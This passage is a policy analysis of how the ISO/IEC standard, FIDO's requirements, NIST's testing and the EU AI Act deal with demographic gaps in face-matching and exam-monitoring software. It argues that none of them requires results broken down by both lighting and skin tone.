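The ISO/IEC standard comes closest to describing this kind of audit. It requires testers to write a plan that states which factors they vary or hold fixed, how they control for others, how many people they need and the size of effect they are looking for. They must also note where the test differs from the conditions in which people will use the system. An auditor following the standard would have to describe the lighting if it was one of those factors.

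But neither the planning rules nor the titles of the standard's clauses mention lighting. The standard also gives no guidance on finding the cause of a gap and sets no limit on how large one may be. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that the standard calls for both differences and ratios between groups but doesn't prescribe a single fairness score. A tester could apparently comply by running the whole test in one well-lit room and reporting that. ISO/IEC marked the standard for revision in 2025, so its committee could add lighting.

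FIDO's rules are weaker on this point. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024) lists the comparison of demographic groups as optional.

NIST publishes false match rates by region of birth, age and sex, and compares false non-match rates between regions of birth. It doesn't break down either rate by lighting, although it names under-exposure of dark-skinned people as a cause of false non-matches. Under-exposure probably causes some of the false non-matches in its airport photographs, but without a record of the light at each desk, nobody can tell how much of the difference between two regions comes from exposure. Developers submit only their algorithms, so NIST's tests don't measure how a company's own camera performs in a dim room.

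The EU AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that monitors students for cheating during tests, but not face matching used only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Once the rules take effect, Article 13 will require providers to give users instructions that state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for specific groups of people.

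A company that knows its exam software fails in dim rooms would therefore have to disclose this, and might also have to disclose a gap between skin tones. But the article doesn't mention lighting or require results for each combination of lighting and skin tone. The company could report that accuracy falls in dim light and is slightly lower for darker skin, without revealing that most of the failures affect darker-skinned people in dim light.

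Article 10 may help, because it requires training and test data to reflect the setting in which people will use the system. For exam software, that setting includes bedrooms at night. Cook and colleagues point out that the Act also provides for testing in real-world conditions, which would expose a product to ordinary lighting. But such a test separates lighting from skin tone only if someone measures both. A university or government agency can require the four error rates at stated lux levels when it buys the product.
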